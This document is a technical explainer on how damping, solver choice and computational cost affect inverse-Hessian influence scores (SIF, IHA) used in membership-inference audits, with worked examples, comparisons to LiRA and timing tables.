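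Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 10 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. Record A has gradient (3, 0.1) and record B has gradient (1, 0.3). Without damping, A scores 9/10 + 0.01/0.01 = 1.9 and B scores 1/10 + 0.09/0.01 = 9.1. Nearly all of B's score comes from its small component along the flat direction. With δ = 0.2, A scores 9/10.2 + 0.01/0.21 = 0.93 and B scores 1/10.2 + 0.09/0.21 = 0.53.

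Damping has reversed the order of the two scores, although the model and the records are the same. In SIF, a low score is evidence of membership, so A would be the more likely member without damping and B would be with δ = 0.2. The two scores are equal at a δ of about 0.09.

When δ is much larger than every curvature, all the denominators are nearly equal and the score is close to ‖g‖²/δ. The ranking then depends only on the squared length of the gradient, which is 9.01 for A and 1.09 for B. SIF comes close to this limit even without an explicit δ, because stopping an iterative estimate early has what Wang, Nguyen and colleagues call an implicit damping effect. If the largest curvature is scaled to 1, SIF's single step gives a completely flat direction a weight of 2, the same as a δ of 0.5 would.

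In linear regression, damping removes only part of the membership signal. Without it, a record with leverage h has a score as a member that is (1 − h)³ times its score as a non-member. Damping affects only the factor that comes from the record's own curvature. If h_δ is the leverage computed with the damped matrix, the ratio becomes

(1 − h)²(1 − h_δ).

As δ grows, h_δ falls to zero and the ratio approaches (1 − h)², the same as for the loss. For a record with h = 0.2, the ratio rises from 0.512 to 0.64. Heavy damping therefore removes self-influence's small advantage over the loss in this model, but leaves the rest of the signal.

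### Why the undamped inverse fails

Some directions have no curvature. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the minima of neural networks are usually not isolated points and that their Hessians lack full rank. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction the same, so the loss is flat along that path. A linear model can also have flat directions. For example, some corner pixels are black in every MNIST training image, so the training data don't determine the weights on those pixels.

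Without damping, the inverse divides by zero in directions where the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, or by the tiny number that rounding leaves in place of zero. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so if the largest eigenvalue is 10, rounding can turn a true zero into 0.000001 or −0.000001. A gradient component of 0.01 along that direction then adds 100 or −100 to the score, and the sign depends only on the rounding error.

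A matrix whose largest and smallest eigenvalues differ this much in size is called ill-conditioned. In the two-parameter example, the ratio between them is 1,000 without damping and about 49 with δ = 0.2. A lower ratio also helps iterative methods converge, which is one reason for the choice of damping in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025).

Negative eigenvalues are a different problem. A true minimum has none, but training often stops before reaching one. The Hessian of a network's loss is the sum of two parts. The first, the Gauss–Newton matrix, has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the network's outputs, as the usual losses are. The second combines the remaining errors with the curvature of the outputs and can have eigenvalues of either sign. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*,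 drop the second part and damp the first. Any positive δ then makes all the eigenvalues positive, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes.

With the full Hessian, a positive δ can make the problem worse. Suppose one eigenvalue is −0.05 and a record's gradient has a component of 0.1 along that direction. Without damping, this component contributes 0.01/(−0.05) = −0.2 to the score. With δ = 0.049, it contributes −10, and with δ = 0.051, it contributes +10. At δ = 0.05, the inverse doesn't exist. The problem goes away only when δ is well above 0.05. At δ = 0.2, for example, the contribution is 0.07.

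*Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026) uses δ = 0.01 in every experiment, which is too small to make an eigenvalue of −0.05 positive. However, it computes the Hessian only for the last layer, where the usual classification loss is convex and any negative eigenvalues should come from rounding. Suri and colleagues used the full Hessian and found eigenvalues near zero and small negative ones, most of which they think came from precision errors.

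### Why IHA is more sensitive to δ

IHA's first term, I₁, uses the squared length of the record's iHVP. Without weight decay, the damped version is

I₁ = (1/n)·Σ gᵢ²/(σᵢ + δ)²,

where n is the number of training records. The denominator is now squared. The second term, I₂, also has a squared denominator, because it multiplies two iHVPs together. Raising δ from 0.01 to 0.2 makes the weight on a completely flat direction 20 times smaller in self-influence and 400 times smaller in IHA.

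The table gives both quantities for records A and B.

| δ | Self-influence, A | Self-influence, B | Squared length of iHVP, A | Squared length of iHVP, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 9.10 | 100.1 | 900.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.40 | 4.60 | 25.1 | 225.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.065 | 0.029 |

The order of A and B by self-influence reverses when δ reaches 0.09, but their order by iHVP length reverses only when δ reaches 1.1. At δ = 0.2, for example, A has the higher self-influence but B still has the longer iHVP. A value of δ that suits one score may therefore be wrong for the other.

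A very large δ also harms IHA by making the loss term dominate its score. I₁ and I₂ shrink roughly like 1/δ², while the loss does not depend on δ. Because the loss has a plus sign, IHA then ranks poorly predicted records as the most likely members.

The theorem behind IHA contains no δ, so if all its assumptions held, the best value of δ would be zero. When SGD scatters the parameters equally in every direction, how well the score works for one record depends on the ratio of the gap between its member and non-member scores to the noise from where SGD happened to stop. In the example, a δ of 0.2 keeps 58% of the best possible ratio for record B and only 11% for record A. If damping improves the score in practice, the reason must therefore be errors in the computed Hessian or assumptions of the theory that don't hold.

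An undamped inverse gives the most weight to flat directions, where numerical error and incomplete convergence are both likely. Rounding errors there are large compared with the curvature, and SGD takes longest to settle in those directions.

### Damping or discarding

The alternative to damping is to discard every eigenvalue below a threshold, along with its eigenvector, and invert what remains. Suri and colleagues call this a low-rank approximation. With a threshold of 0.1, the two-parameter example loses its flat direction, and the self-influence is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. With a threshold of 0.005, the scores stay at 1.9 for A and 9.1 for B.

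Discarding directions with curvature below a positive threshold removes all negative eigenvalues, so none of them can make the score extremely large. But it treats directions with similar curvature very differently. With a threshold of 0.1, a direction with curvature 0.101 gets a weight of 9.9, close to the maximum of 10, while one with curvature 0.099 gets none. Damping with δ = 0.1 gives both a weight of about 5.

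The discarded directions may also contain evidence about membership. In linear regression, a member adds curvature in any direction where its features have a nonzero component, so if a record's gradient has a component along a direction with exactly zero curvature, the model cannot have trained on that record. For example, an image might have a bright pixel where every training image is black. Damping gives such a component a large but finite weight, while discarding the direction leaves it out of the score.

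Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the flat directions matter for influence estimates. They used an approximate set of eigenvectors to restrict the iHVP to different ranges of curvature, and found that the low-curvature parts were essential for predicting what happens when a model is retrained on other subsets of the data. Suri and colleagues compared the two remedies directly on membership inference, which that experiment didn't cover. The table shows IHA's AUC.

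| Dataset | Discard below 0.01 | Discard below 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Odd | 0.521 | 0.530 | 0.513 | 0.535 | 0.542 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.551 | 0.557 | 0.533 | 0.582 | 0.594 |

Discarding flat directions worked better than damping at a setting of 0.01, but damping worked better at 0.1. At 0.01, damping gives very flat directions a weight of up to 100 in each iHVP, which seems to add more noise than signal. At 0.1, it limits the weight to about 10, and keeping those directions seems to work better than removing them. So flat directions probably contain some information about membership, but not enough to justify the weight the theory gives them.

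The best AUC on both datasets came at the largest δ in the table, so the comparison does not show where the optimum lies. On FashionMNIST, where LiRA's AUC was 0.578, IHA is clearly worse than LiRA at δ = 0.01, almost equal at 0.1, and slightly ahead only at 0.2. Suri and colleagues chose 0.2 for their main results because it gave the best attack AUC on their datasets. With so few settings to choose from, this probably inflates the results only a little, but an auditor who has to choose δ in advance should not expect to do as well.

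### The four-layer network

The clearest evidence that δ does not transfer between models comes from a four-layer network that Suri and colleagues trained on Purchase-100(S), the smaller version of the shopping dataset.

| Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHA, δ = 0.2 | 0.691 | 1.14% | 0.16% |
| IHA, δ = 0.5 | 0.768 | 13.11% | 12.12% |
| LiRA | 0.843 | 25.17% | 9.09% |

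With δ = 0.2, which had worked well on the two-layer networks, IHA was barely better than guessing at low false-positive rates. Raising δ to 0.5 increased its AUC by 0.077 and its TPR at 0.1% FPR about 76-fold. IHA then had a higher TPR than LiRA at that FPR, but its AUC was still much lower.

Suri and colleagues attribute the poor first result to a mismatch between δ and the larger model's eigenvalues, but they don't report those eigenvalues, so the kind of mismatch is unclear. If one eigenvalue was close to −0.2, adding 0.2 would have produced a denominator near zero and extreme scores for some non-members. Even a few such scores would sharply lower the TPR at 0.1% FPR, where the test can wrongly flag only one non-member in a thousand, but they would affect the AUC much less. Conjugate gradients, the iterative solver used for this network, may also have contributed, because it is designed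 for matrices with only positive eigenvalues.

Suri and colleagues report that performance falls again on every architecture when δ becomes too large. They think the remaining gap to LiRA probably comes from IHA's lack of reference models, because IHA does better at the lowest false-positive rate. But they report results for the network at only two values of δ, so a better value between or above them could also close some of the gap.

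### What δ means

Damping began as a numerical repair, but it also has a meaning in terms of the model. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* shows that it is equivalent to a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters θ̂. Give record z a small extra weight ε, and let the parameters minimise

R(θ) + εL(z, θ) + (δ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²,

where R is the average training loss and L is the loss on z. Repeating the earlier derivation with the new term gives

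dθ̂/dε = −(H + δI)⁻¹g.

The penalty acts like a spring that holds the parameters in place. It makes little difference in steep directions, where the data resist movement more strongly than the spring does, but it provides nearly all the resistance in flat directions. With 1,000 training records, the undamped formula predicts that deleting record B would move the parameters by 0.03 along the flat direction. Damping with δ = 0.2 reduces this to 0.0014.

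Damping is applied after training and does not change the model, whereas weight decay adds a similar term during training and pulls the parameters towards zero. Including the weight decay in the Hessian would not have given IHA enough damping, since δ = 0.2 is 400 times the weight decay that Suri and colleagues used.

Damping also resembles a limit on training time. Bae and colleagues note that the damped estimate is close to the result of running gradient descent from the trained parameters for a limited number of steps after the data changes. For a quadratic loss, t steps at learning rate η correspond very roughly to δ = 1/(ηt). At a learning rate of 0.01 without momentum, δ = 0.2 corresponds to about 500 steps and δ = 0.5 to about 200.

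A larger δ makes the estimate easier to compute but moves it further from ordinary retraining. Bae and colleagues measured this on a small network trained on a tenth of MNIST. More damping reduced both the solver's error and the error from treating the model's response to a change in the data as linear, but it widened the gap between retraining with the damping term and retraining without it.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, arrive at the same constant from a probability distribution. Instead of inverting a Hessian, they sample parameters around the trained ones, with density proportional to

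exp(−total training loss − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²).

They measure the influence of one record on another by how the two losses vary together across the samples. For a record's influence on itself, this is the variance of its own loss. If the training loss is quadratic and the record's loss is nearly linear over the sampled region, that variance is

g·(nH + γI)⁻¹g = (1/n)·g·(H + δI)⁻¹g, with δ = γ/n.

Damped self-influence therefore estimates how much the loss on a record varies among models close to the trained one. The localization strength, γ, determines how close those models are. With 25,000 training records and δ = 0.2, γ is 5,000, and the sampled parameters have a standard deviation of about 0.014 along a flat direction.

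The distribution suggests scaling δ differently with dataset size. As the dataset grows, a fixed γ makes δ shrink like 1/n, so a tester who always adds 0.2 to the averaged Hessian is implicitly raising γ. Neither interpretation provides the right value. Kreer and colleagues say they lack a rigorous understanding of how to choose γ, even though it is part of the definition of what they measure.

### A rule for choosing δ without retraining

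Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) propose a way to choose δ from a single trained model in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*. They aim to maximise the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a standard measure of influence estimates. To compute the LDS for one test record, researchers train many models on random subsets of the training data. For each subset, they add up the estimated influences of its records on the test record. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' actual outputs for the test record.

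The LDS can depend heavily on δ. With one iterative method, raising δ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled it. Tuning δ directly is expensive, because evaluating the LDS can take hundreds or thousands of retrained models. Wang, Deng and colleagues prove, under technical assumptions, that a closely related measure improves as δ first rises from zero. They then derive a condition under which a further increase still helps. One side of the condition requires retrained models, but the other does not:

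ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃), where t_k = Σ σᵢfᵢ²/(σᵢ + δ)^k.

Here fᵢ is a component of the gradient of the model's output for a test record, and the σᵢ are the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the training records' gradients and used in place of the Hessian. The indicator ξ is a weighted average of the factors 1/(σᵢ + δ) divided by their weighted root mean square. It is close to 1 when the inverse scales all the relevant directions about equally, as with a very large δ, and low when a few flat directions dominate.

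The rule is to choose the δ that brings the average ξ over some test records closest to 0.5. The value 0.5 comes from experiments, not from the proof, and 0.4 or 0.6 works about as well. Wang, Deng and colleagues tested the rule in six settings, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a network that generates music. It generally gave a good LDS, much better than without damping and often close to the best available.

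They also tested a simpler rule that sets δ to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues, such as the median. No single percentile worked well everywhere. This counts against Suri and colleagues' suggestion that some percentile would ideally determine δ for IHA, although the test measured LDS, not membership.

A δ that maximises the LDS need not be good for membership inference. The LDS measures how well a method predicts the way a model's outputs change with its training data, but in the linear-regression example, a perfectly accurate estimate of a record's effect on its own loss carried no membership signal. The LDS also compares subsets of the training data for one test record at a time, while a membership test must rank many records, including non-members, on a single scale. In addition, IHA's squared denominators respond to δ differently from the influence estimates that the rule was designed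 for.

Damping can have little effect on how well influence estimates predict the result of removing records, yet a larger effect on membership inference. Heo and colleagues varied δ from 0.005 to 0.1 for small networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and checked how well influence estimates predicted the effect of removing groups of records. Their own estimator was almost unaffected, and standard influence functions were only somewhat less stable. For membership inference, raising δ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased IHA's AUC on FashionMNIST from 0.533 to 0.582, which made its lead over guessing about two and a half times as large. This is not a controlled comparison, because the networks and curvature matrices differ.

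### Fixing δ before an audit

An auditor can fix δ in advance without using membership labels, but no published rule reliably finds a good value for membership inference. Suri and colleagues leave open how to choose δ. The ξ rule is a candidate, since it needs only the trained model, its training data and some test records, but nobody has tested it on SIF or IHA.

The eigenvalues set a lower limit on δ. If the most negative one is −0.2, δ should be well above 0.2, and the auditor can check this without knowing which candidate records are members. This limit prevents the exploding scores described above but does not determine how much weight the remaining flat directions should get.

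Most auditors who could run IHA already know which records are members, because the attack requires the rest of the training data. They can choose δ on one group of members and non-members and report results on another, which prevents the search from inflating the result. If they have computed the eigenvectors of the Hessian, trying another δ takes little computation, because only the denominators change. Trying several values reduces the risk of missing a leak. An auditor who tested the four-layer network only at δ = 0.2 would have caught 0.16% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and might have concluded that the network leaked almost nothing.

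## What does an inverse-Hessian-vector product cost, exactly and by iteration?

An auditor can compute the whole Hessian and its eigenvectors only for small networks. For an ordinary image classifier, the Hessian alone would take up hundreds of terabytes. For larger networks, the auditor has to approximate the iHVP iteratively, using Hessian-vector products. Suri and colleagues timed both methods on one small network and found that exact inversion was faster when testing more than about 30 records.

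### Forming and inverting the matrix

A model with p parameters has a Hessian H with p² entries, and each entry is an average over the n training records. Computing H takes on the order of np² operations and inverting it takes on the order of p³, so Cohen and Giryes give the total as np² + p³. The auditor does this once per model. For each record, the auditor then only has to compute the gradient g and multiply it by the stored inverse, and the multiplication takes about p² operations.

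For the Purchase-100 network of Suri and colleagues, with 22,532 parameters and 80,000 training records, np² is about 41 trillion and p³ about 11 trillion, so forming the matrix takes more work than inverting it. Factoring H + δI into two triangular matrices can replace inverting it and takes about a third of the arithmetic. An eigendecomposition takes several times longer than either, but it can then be reused for another δ with almost no extra computation.

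Memory is the harder limit. The table assumes four bytes for each entry.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for H |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model for MNIST-Odd | 785 | 2.5 MB |
| Two-layer network for FashionMNIST | 4,780 | 91 MB |
| Two-layer network for Purchase-100 | 22,532 | 2 GB |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 500 TB |
| Language model | 7 billion | 196 exabytes |

The Hessian H of one of Cohen and Giryes's ResNet18s would fill the memory of about 45,000 graphics cards like the 11 GB one they used. H is symmetric, so storing half of its entries would be enough, but that would still take about 22,500 cards.

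### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

Iterative methods need only the product of H with a vector v, called a Hessian-vector product. Barak Pearlmutter showed in the 1990s how to compute it exactly without forming H. Let R be the average training loss. Its gradient ∇R is a vector, so the dot product ∇R·v is a single number that depends on the parameters. Differentiating that number, with v held constant, gives

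Hv = ∇(∇R·v).

The function R = x²y has two parameters, x and y, and its gradient is (2xy, x²). The dot product of this gradient with v = (1, 1) is 2xy + x², and the gradient of that dot product is (2y + 2x, 2x). At x = 1 and y = 3, this equals (8, 2). The full Hessian at that point has rows (6, 2) and (2, 0), and multiplying it by v also gives (8, 2).

Backpropagation, the standard way to train networks, computes the gradient of a single number with a small multiple of the computation needed for the number. Applying it twice to get Hv therefore takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient over the same records. *Rod Flow* (2026) describes an equivalent method. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v, so it can be computed by forward-mode differentiation, which follows one direction of change through a calculation. Time and memory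 both grow in proportion to p instead of p².

Backpropagation makes the product Hv faster to compute because it returns all p components together. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that forward-mode differentiation alone yields u·Hv for one pair of vectors u and v at a time, so a single product Hv would take p evaluations.

In *Hessian Surgery* (2026), one Hessian-vector product for ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 23 million parameters, took about 5 seconds on a laptop-class processor with 128 images. Recovering the whole Hessian this way would take one product per parameter, or more than three and a half years. A single product over 25,000 images would take about 16 minutes on the same processor. A graphics card would be much faster, but an iterative method repeats the product many times for every record tested.

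An exact method can also avoid storing H. *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (Rahimi, 2026) uses the layered structure of a network to solve for the iHVP in time and memory that grow linearly with the number of layers, but both also grow with the cube of the number of parameters and activations in each layer. For a hundred layers of 1,000 parameters each, this could take about 10,000 times less arithmetic than inverting the full matrix. The Purchase-100 network would gain very little, because 85% of its parameters are in one layer.

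### Conjugate gradients

The damped iHVP is the vector u that solves (H + δI)u = g. The conjugate gradient method finds u by repeatedly improving a guess. At each step, the residual r is the difference between g and (H + δI) times the current guess, and d is the direction in which the guess moves next.

1. Start with u = 0, and set both r and d equal to g.
2. Compute q = (H + δI)d, which takes one Hessian-vector product.
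3. Compute the step length a = (r·r)/(d·q) and add a·d to u.
4. Subtract a·q from r. Let b be the new value of r·r divided by the old one.
5. Replace d with r + b·d and return to step 2, unless the residual is small enough to stop.

The choice of b keeps each new direction from undoing the progress along earlier ones. Without rounding errors, the method reaches the exact answer in at most as many steps as H has distinct eigenvalues.

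The iteration takes two steps on the two-parameter example from the discussion of damping, with curvatures of 10 and 0.01 and δ = 0.2. Record B has gradient (1, 0.3). Its estimated self-influence is 0.12 after one step and reaches the exact value, 0.53, after two. Most of B's score comes from the flat direction, and the first step recovers very little of that contribution.

In a real network, the number of steps depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest damped curvatures,

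κ = (σmax + δ)/(σmin + δ).

The number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows at most in proportion to √κ. Suppose the largest curvature is 10 and the smallest is zero. With δ = 0.2, κ is 51, and the standard error bound guarantees an error below 1% after 19 steps. With δ a hundred times smaller, at 0.002, κ is 5,001 and the same guarantee takes 188 steps, about ten times as many. Real runs often finish sooner because the eigenvalues of a network's Hessian tend to cluster.

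In practice, people stop the iteration early. The experiments in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026), which do not involve membership inference, stop when the residual is less than a tenth as long as the original vector (1% in squared length), or after 20 steps.

A rule like this can be too loose for IHA. Record A in the two-parameter example has gradient (3, 0.1). After one step its residual is only 3% as long as its gradient, so the rule would stop there. Its self-influence would be 0.88, close to the exact 0.93, but the squared length of its iHVP, which IHA needs for the term I₁, would be 0.09 instead of the exact 0.31. The remaining residual lies almost entirely along the flat direction, where the inverse magnifies it most. Suri and colleagues warn more generally that I₁ requires an iHVP of accurate length and that I₂ also requires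 its direction to be accurate.

Conjugate gradients also need the same matrix at every step. If each product used a fresh random batch of records, the search directions would no longer be conjugate to one another, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues note that the method works poorly with this kind of noise. Every step therefore has to use the whole training set, or at least the same fixed subset.

### LiSSA, a series that stops early

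SIF uses a method that tolerates random batches. LiSSA, the stochastic estimate that Koh and Liang applied to influence functions, starts from a fact about ordinary numbers. For any a between 0 and 2,

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)³ + …

The same series works for matrices. Choose a step size s small enough that s(H + δI) has all its eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Adding up the series one term at a time is then the same as starting at u = 0 and repeating

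u ← u + s(g − (H + δI)u).

Each step adds s times the current residual. LiSSA replaces H with its value on a small random batch, so a step takes little compute however large the training set is.

Leaving the sampling noise aside, the effect of stopping after T steps is easy to work out. Along a direction with curvature σ, the exact damped inverse multiplies the gradient by 1/(σ + δ). After T steps, the series multiplies it by

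[1 − (1 − s(σ + δ))ᵀ]/(σ + δ), where the raised T is a power.

This weight cannot exceed sT, because each step adds at most s. The limit hardly matters in a steep direction, where the correct weight is small, but in a flat direction it can matter more than δ. The table shows the weights for a largest curvature of 10, δ = 0.01 and s = 0.09, which is just inside the safe range.

| Steps | Weight at curvature 10 | Weight at curvature 0 | Upper limit sT |
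|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 8.6 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 59 | 90 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 99 | 450 |
| Exact | 0.10 | 100 | |

The result is correct along the steep direction after a few steps but takes thousands along the flat one. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues show that stopping after T steps has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(sT) to δ. After 100 steps in this example, the extra damping is 0.11, eleven times the δ the auditor chose.

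LiSSA needs many more steps than conjugate gradients because its step count grows with κ instead of √κ. In the example, LiSSA takes about 5,100 steps to reach an error of 1% in the flat direction, while the bound for conjugate gradients gives 84. But each LiSSA step processes only one batch, while each conjugate-gradient step processes the whole training set. With 80,000 training records and batches of 100, LiSSA's 5,100 steps process as many records as six or seven passes through the training set, compared with 84 passes for conjugate gradients.

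Each batch has a slightly different Hessian, so the estimate keeps fluctuating, and LiSSA averages several independent runs to reduce this noise. Averaging doesn't remove the extra damping, because every run stops after the same number of steps. The step size is also hard to choose. If it is too large, the estimate diverges along steep directions, and if it is too small, the estimate barely changes along flat ones. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tried step sizes from 1 down to 0.00001 on four datasets and found that the quality of the influence estimates depended strongly on the choice. The best step size was 1 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

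*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* varied the number of steps and the step size on an MNIST network with 110,000 parameters, using a related method built on the same truncated series. The match with retrained models improved sharply over roughly the first 200 steps and then levelled off. Results were steadiest at a step size of 0.03, where 200 steps imply extra damping of about 0.17. At the largest step size, very long runs made the estimates slightly worse.

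Running the iteration for very few steps can make influence estimates much less accurate. Zhang and Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, flipped 20% of the training labels in four text-classification tasks and used influence estimates from a fine-tuned language model to find the flipped labels. LiSSA with ten steps had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.67, compared with 0.79 to 0.83 for the full influence function. A plain dot product of gradients, which doesn't use the Hessian, beat LiSSA on every task.

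Truncation alone probably can't explain that last result. Stopping the series immediately gives little more than the plain dot product, so ten steps should fall somewhere between the dot product and the full calculation. A badly chosen step size or noisy batches seem more likely causes.

### How far SIF's recursion gets

SIF takes a single step, which can at most double the weight on a flat direction relative to the steepest one. AdaSIF uses a recursion depth of eight, which raises the limit to nine times because starting at g instead of zero counts as one extra step. In the two-parameter example, the exact inverse gives the flat direction 49 times the weight of the steep one, even with δ = 0.2. AdaSIF also repeats the estimate and averages the results, which reduces noise but does not raise the limit.

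Cohen and Giryes do not state the step size or any damping term in either version of the paper, so we cannot calculate the limit in absolute terms. The step size may also explain why some non-members had large negative scores, which exact self-influence at a minimum cannot produce. With one step of size s, the estimate turns negative when the sampled curvature along the gradient exceeds 2/s, which is outside the range where the series converges. A single record that the model predicts badly could easily have curvature this high.

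### Measured times for IHA and LiRA

Suri and colleagues timed the attacks on 100 random members, using the two-layer Purchase-100 network.

| Test | Preparation | Time per record | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss test | None | 0.004 s | 906 MB |
| IHA, exact | 43 minutes | 0.16 s | 4,228 MB |
| IHA, conjugate gradients | None | 85 s | 1,638 MB |
| LiRA | 192 minutes | 0.07 s | 1,228 MB |

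Preparation means computing and inverting the Hessian for exact IHA, and training the reference models for LiRA. Exact IHA's peak memory is about the size of two 2 GB matrices, probably H and its inverse.

Which test is fastest depends on how many records the auditor checks. Exact IHA needs 2,580 seconds of preparation but then takes 0.16 seconds per record, compared with 85 for conjugate gradients, so it becomes faster after 2,580/(85 − 0.16), or about 30 records. LiRA takes 8,940 seconds longer to prepare than exact IHA and saves 0.09 seconds per record, so it becomes faster than exact IHA only near 100,000 records. (The published times are rounded, so the true figure could be from about 90,000 to 110,000.) Conjugate gradients are faster than LiRA for up to about 135 records.

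| Records tested | IHA, exact | IHA, conjugate gradients | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 minutes | 14 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| 100 | 43 minutes | 2.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 1,000 | 46 minutes | 24 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 hours | 10 days | 3.4 hours |
| 100,000 | 5.2 hours | 98 days | 5.1 hours |

These totals are for a single target model. LiRA can reuse its reference models on other targets with the same training recipe and data, as Suri and colleagues did with their 128 models, but IHA needs a new Hessian for every target. Checking 1,000 records on all 128 models would take about 97 hours with exact IHA and less than six with LiRA. IHA therefore saves time for an auditor with one finished model, but not for a researcher comparing many similar models.

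The break-even points also depend heavily on the implementation. Suri and colleagues could not fit the Hessian on their graphics card, so they kept it in main memory, which slowed the exact attack. Forming and inverting the matrix takes roughly 50 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics card with enough memory should finish in a few minutes at most, rather than 43. The 85 seconds for conjugate gradients also seem long for such a small network.

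Counting Hessian-vector products makes the comparison less dependent on the machine. Forming H takes p products and conjugate gradients take k per record, so, ignoring the inversion, the exact method needs fewer products beyond about p/k records. With p = 22,532 and k = 100, that is about 225 records. The measured break-even point was 30 records, so the conjugate-gradient runs probably took more than 100 steps per record or had a lot of overhead.

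Leaving out IHA's two weight-decay terms, which need a second multiplication by the inverse Hessian, would speed up the iterative version most. If the 85 seconds include these terms, dropping them should save about half the time. The auditor needs to compute the iHVP of the whole training set only once per model, so that computation is not an obstacle.

### Do the approximate scores match the exact ones?

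On small networks they do. Suri and colleagues compared the two versions of IHA on the same 10,000 records from each dataset.

| Dataset | AUC, exact | AUC, conjugate gradients | TPR at 0.1% FPR, exact | TPR at 0.1% FPR, conjugate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 0.701 | 0.701 | 7.56% | 7.55% |
| MNIST-Odd | 0.541 | 0.541 | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.593 | 0.592 | 0.85% | 0.86% |

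The agreement at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is more convincing, because a few badly wrong scores among the non-members would have shown up there. It means solver error was negligible on these models. But both versions solve the same equation with the same large δ, so their agreement doesn't show whether δ = 0.2 was a good choice. A smaller δ would have made the equation harder to solve iteratively.

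Suri and colleagues report only the conjugate-gradient version of IHA for the four-layer network, where IHA at first did badly. An exact run would have shown whether the solver contributed to the poor results.

### Running times for SIF

Cohen and Giryes timed their attacks on networks trained on 25,000 Tiny ImageNet images. Fitting means choosing the two thresholds using records whose membership is known.

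| Network | SIF, fitting | SIF, per record | adaSIF, fitting | adaSIF, per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4.67 hours | 0.66 s | 5.31 hours | 16.11 s |
| AlexNet | 4.19 hours | 0.62 s | 4.27 hours | 12.20 s |
| DenseNet | 4.72 hours | 0.68 s | 7.42 hours | 16.39 s |

The boundary-distance attack, the slowest of the black-box tests run, took 20 to 26 seconds per record, while the label rule took less than a thousandth of a second.

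Nearly all of SIF's fitting time goes into computing scores. Its fitting set had 25,000 records, and at 0.66 seconds each that comes to 4.6 hours, almost exactly the time reported for ResNet18. AdaSIF was fitted on 1,000 records because it is much slower. Using ten members and ten non-members would cut SIF's fitting time to about 13 seconds. In the supplement to the 2024 version, using this smaller set changed balanced accuracy by about four percentage points or less on five of six models. On the sixth, a CIFAR-10 network trained without augmentation, balanced accuracy fell from 81.3% to 66.1%.

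SIF's 0.66 seconds and the 85 seconds for conjugate gradients are not directly comparable. The main difference is that SIF takes one step towards the iHVP, while Suri and colleagues ran their solver until its scores matched the exact ones. ResNet18 also has about 500 times as many parameters as the Purchase-100 network, and the two teams used different hardware and software. Neither team timed a fully converged iHVP on a network with millions of parameters.

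## Can the score be computed for networks with millions or billions of parameters?

Replacing the Hessian with a matrix that is much easier to invert makes it feasible to approximate an iHVP even for a language model with billions of parameters. Researchers already use such approximations to trace model outputs back to training data. It is less clear whether the resulting scores can identify members. Almost all tests of these approximations measure how well they predict the effect of retraining, and as of December 2026 no published work appears to have tried an inverse-Hessian membership score on a large language model.

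### The Gauss–Newton matrix

Most of these methods first replace the Hessian H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, the part of H that has no negative eigenvalues under the usual losses. G is the average of JᵀBJ over the training records, where, for each record, J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and B holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs.

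A network with two layers of one weight each multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the loss is half the squared error, both weights are 1, the input is 1 and the target is 4, the Hessian has rows (1, −2) and (−2, 1), and its eigenvalues are 3 and −1. G has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. If the target were 1, the error would be zero and the two matrices would be identical. Replacing the Hessian with G therefore changes the matrix most where the model fits its training data badly.

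Self-influence computed from G with positive damping cannot be negative, so SIF would no longer need its lower threshold. A record's own contribution to G is also never negative, so one step of the linear-regression argument holds for G even though it fails for the full Hessian of a deep network. However, training on the record can still change what the other records contribute.

### K-FAC

G has as many entries as H, so it needs to be simplified further. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's curvature with two small matrices.

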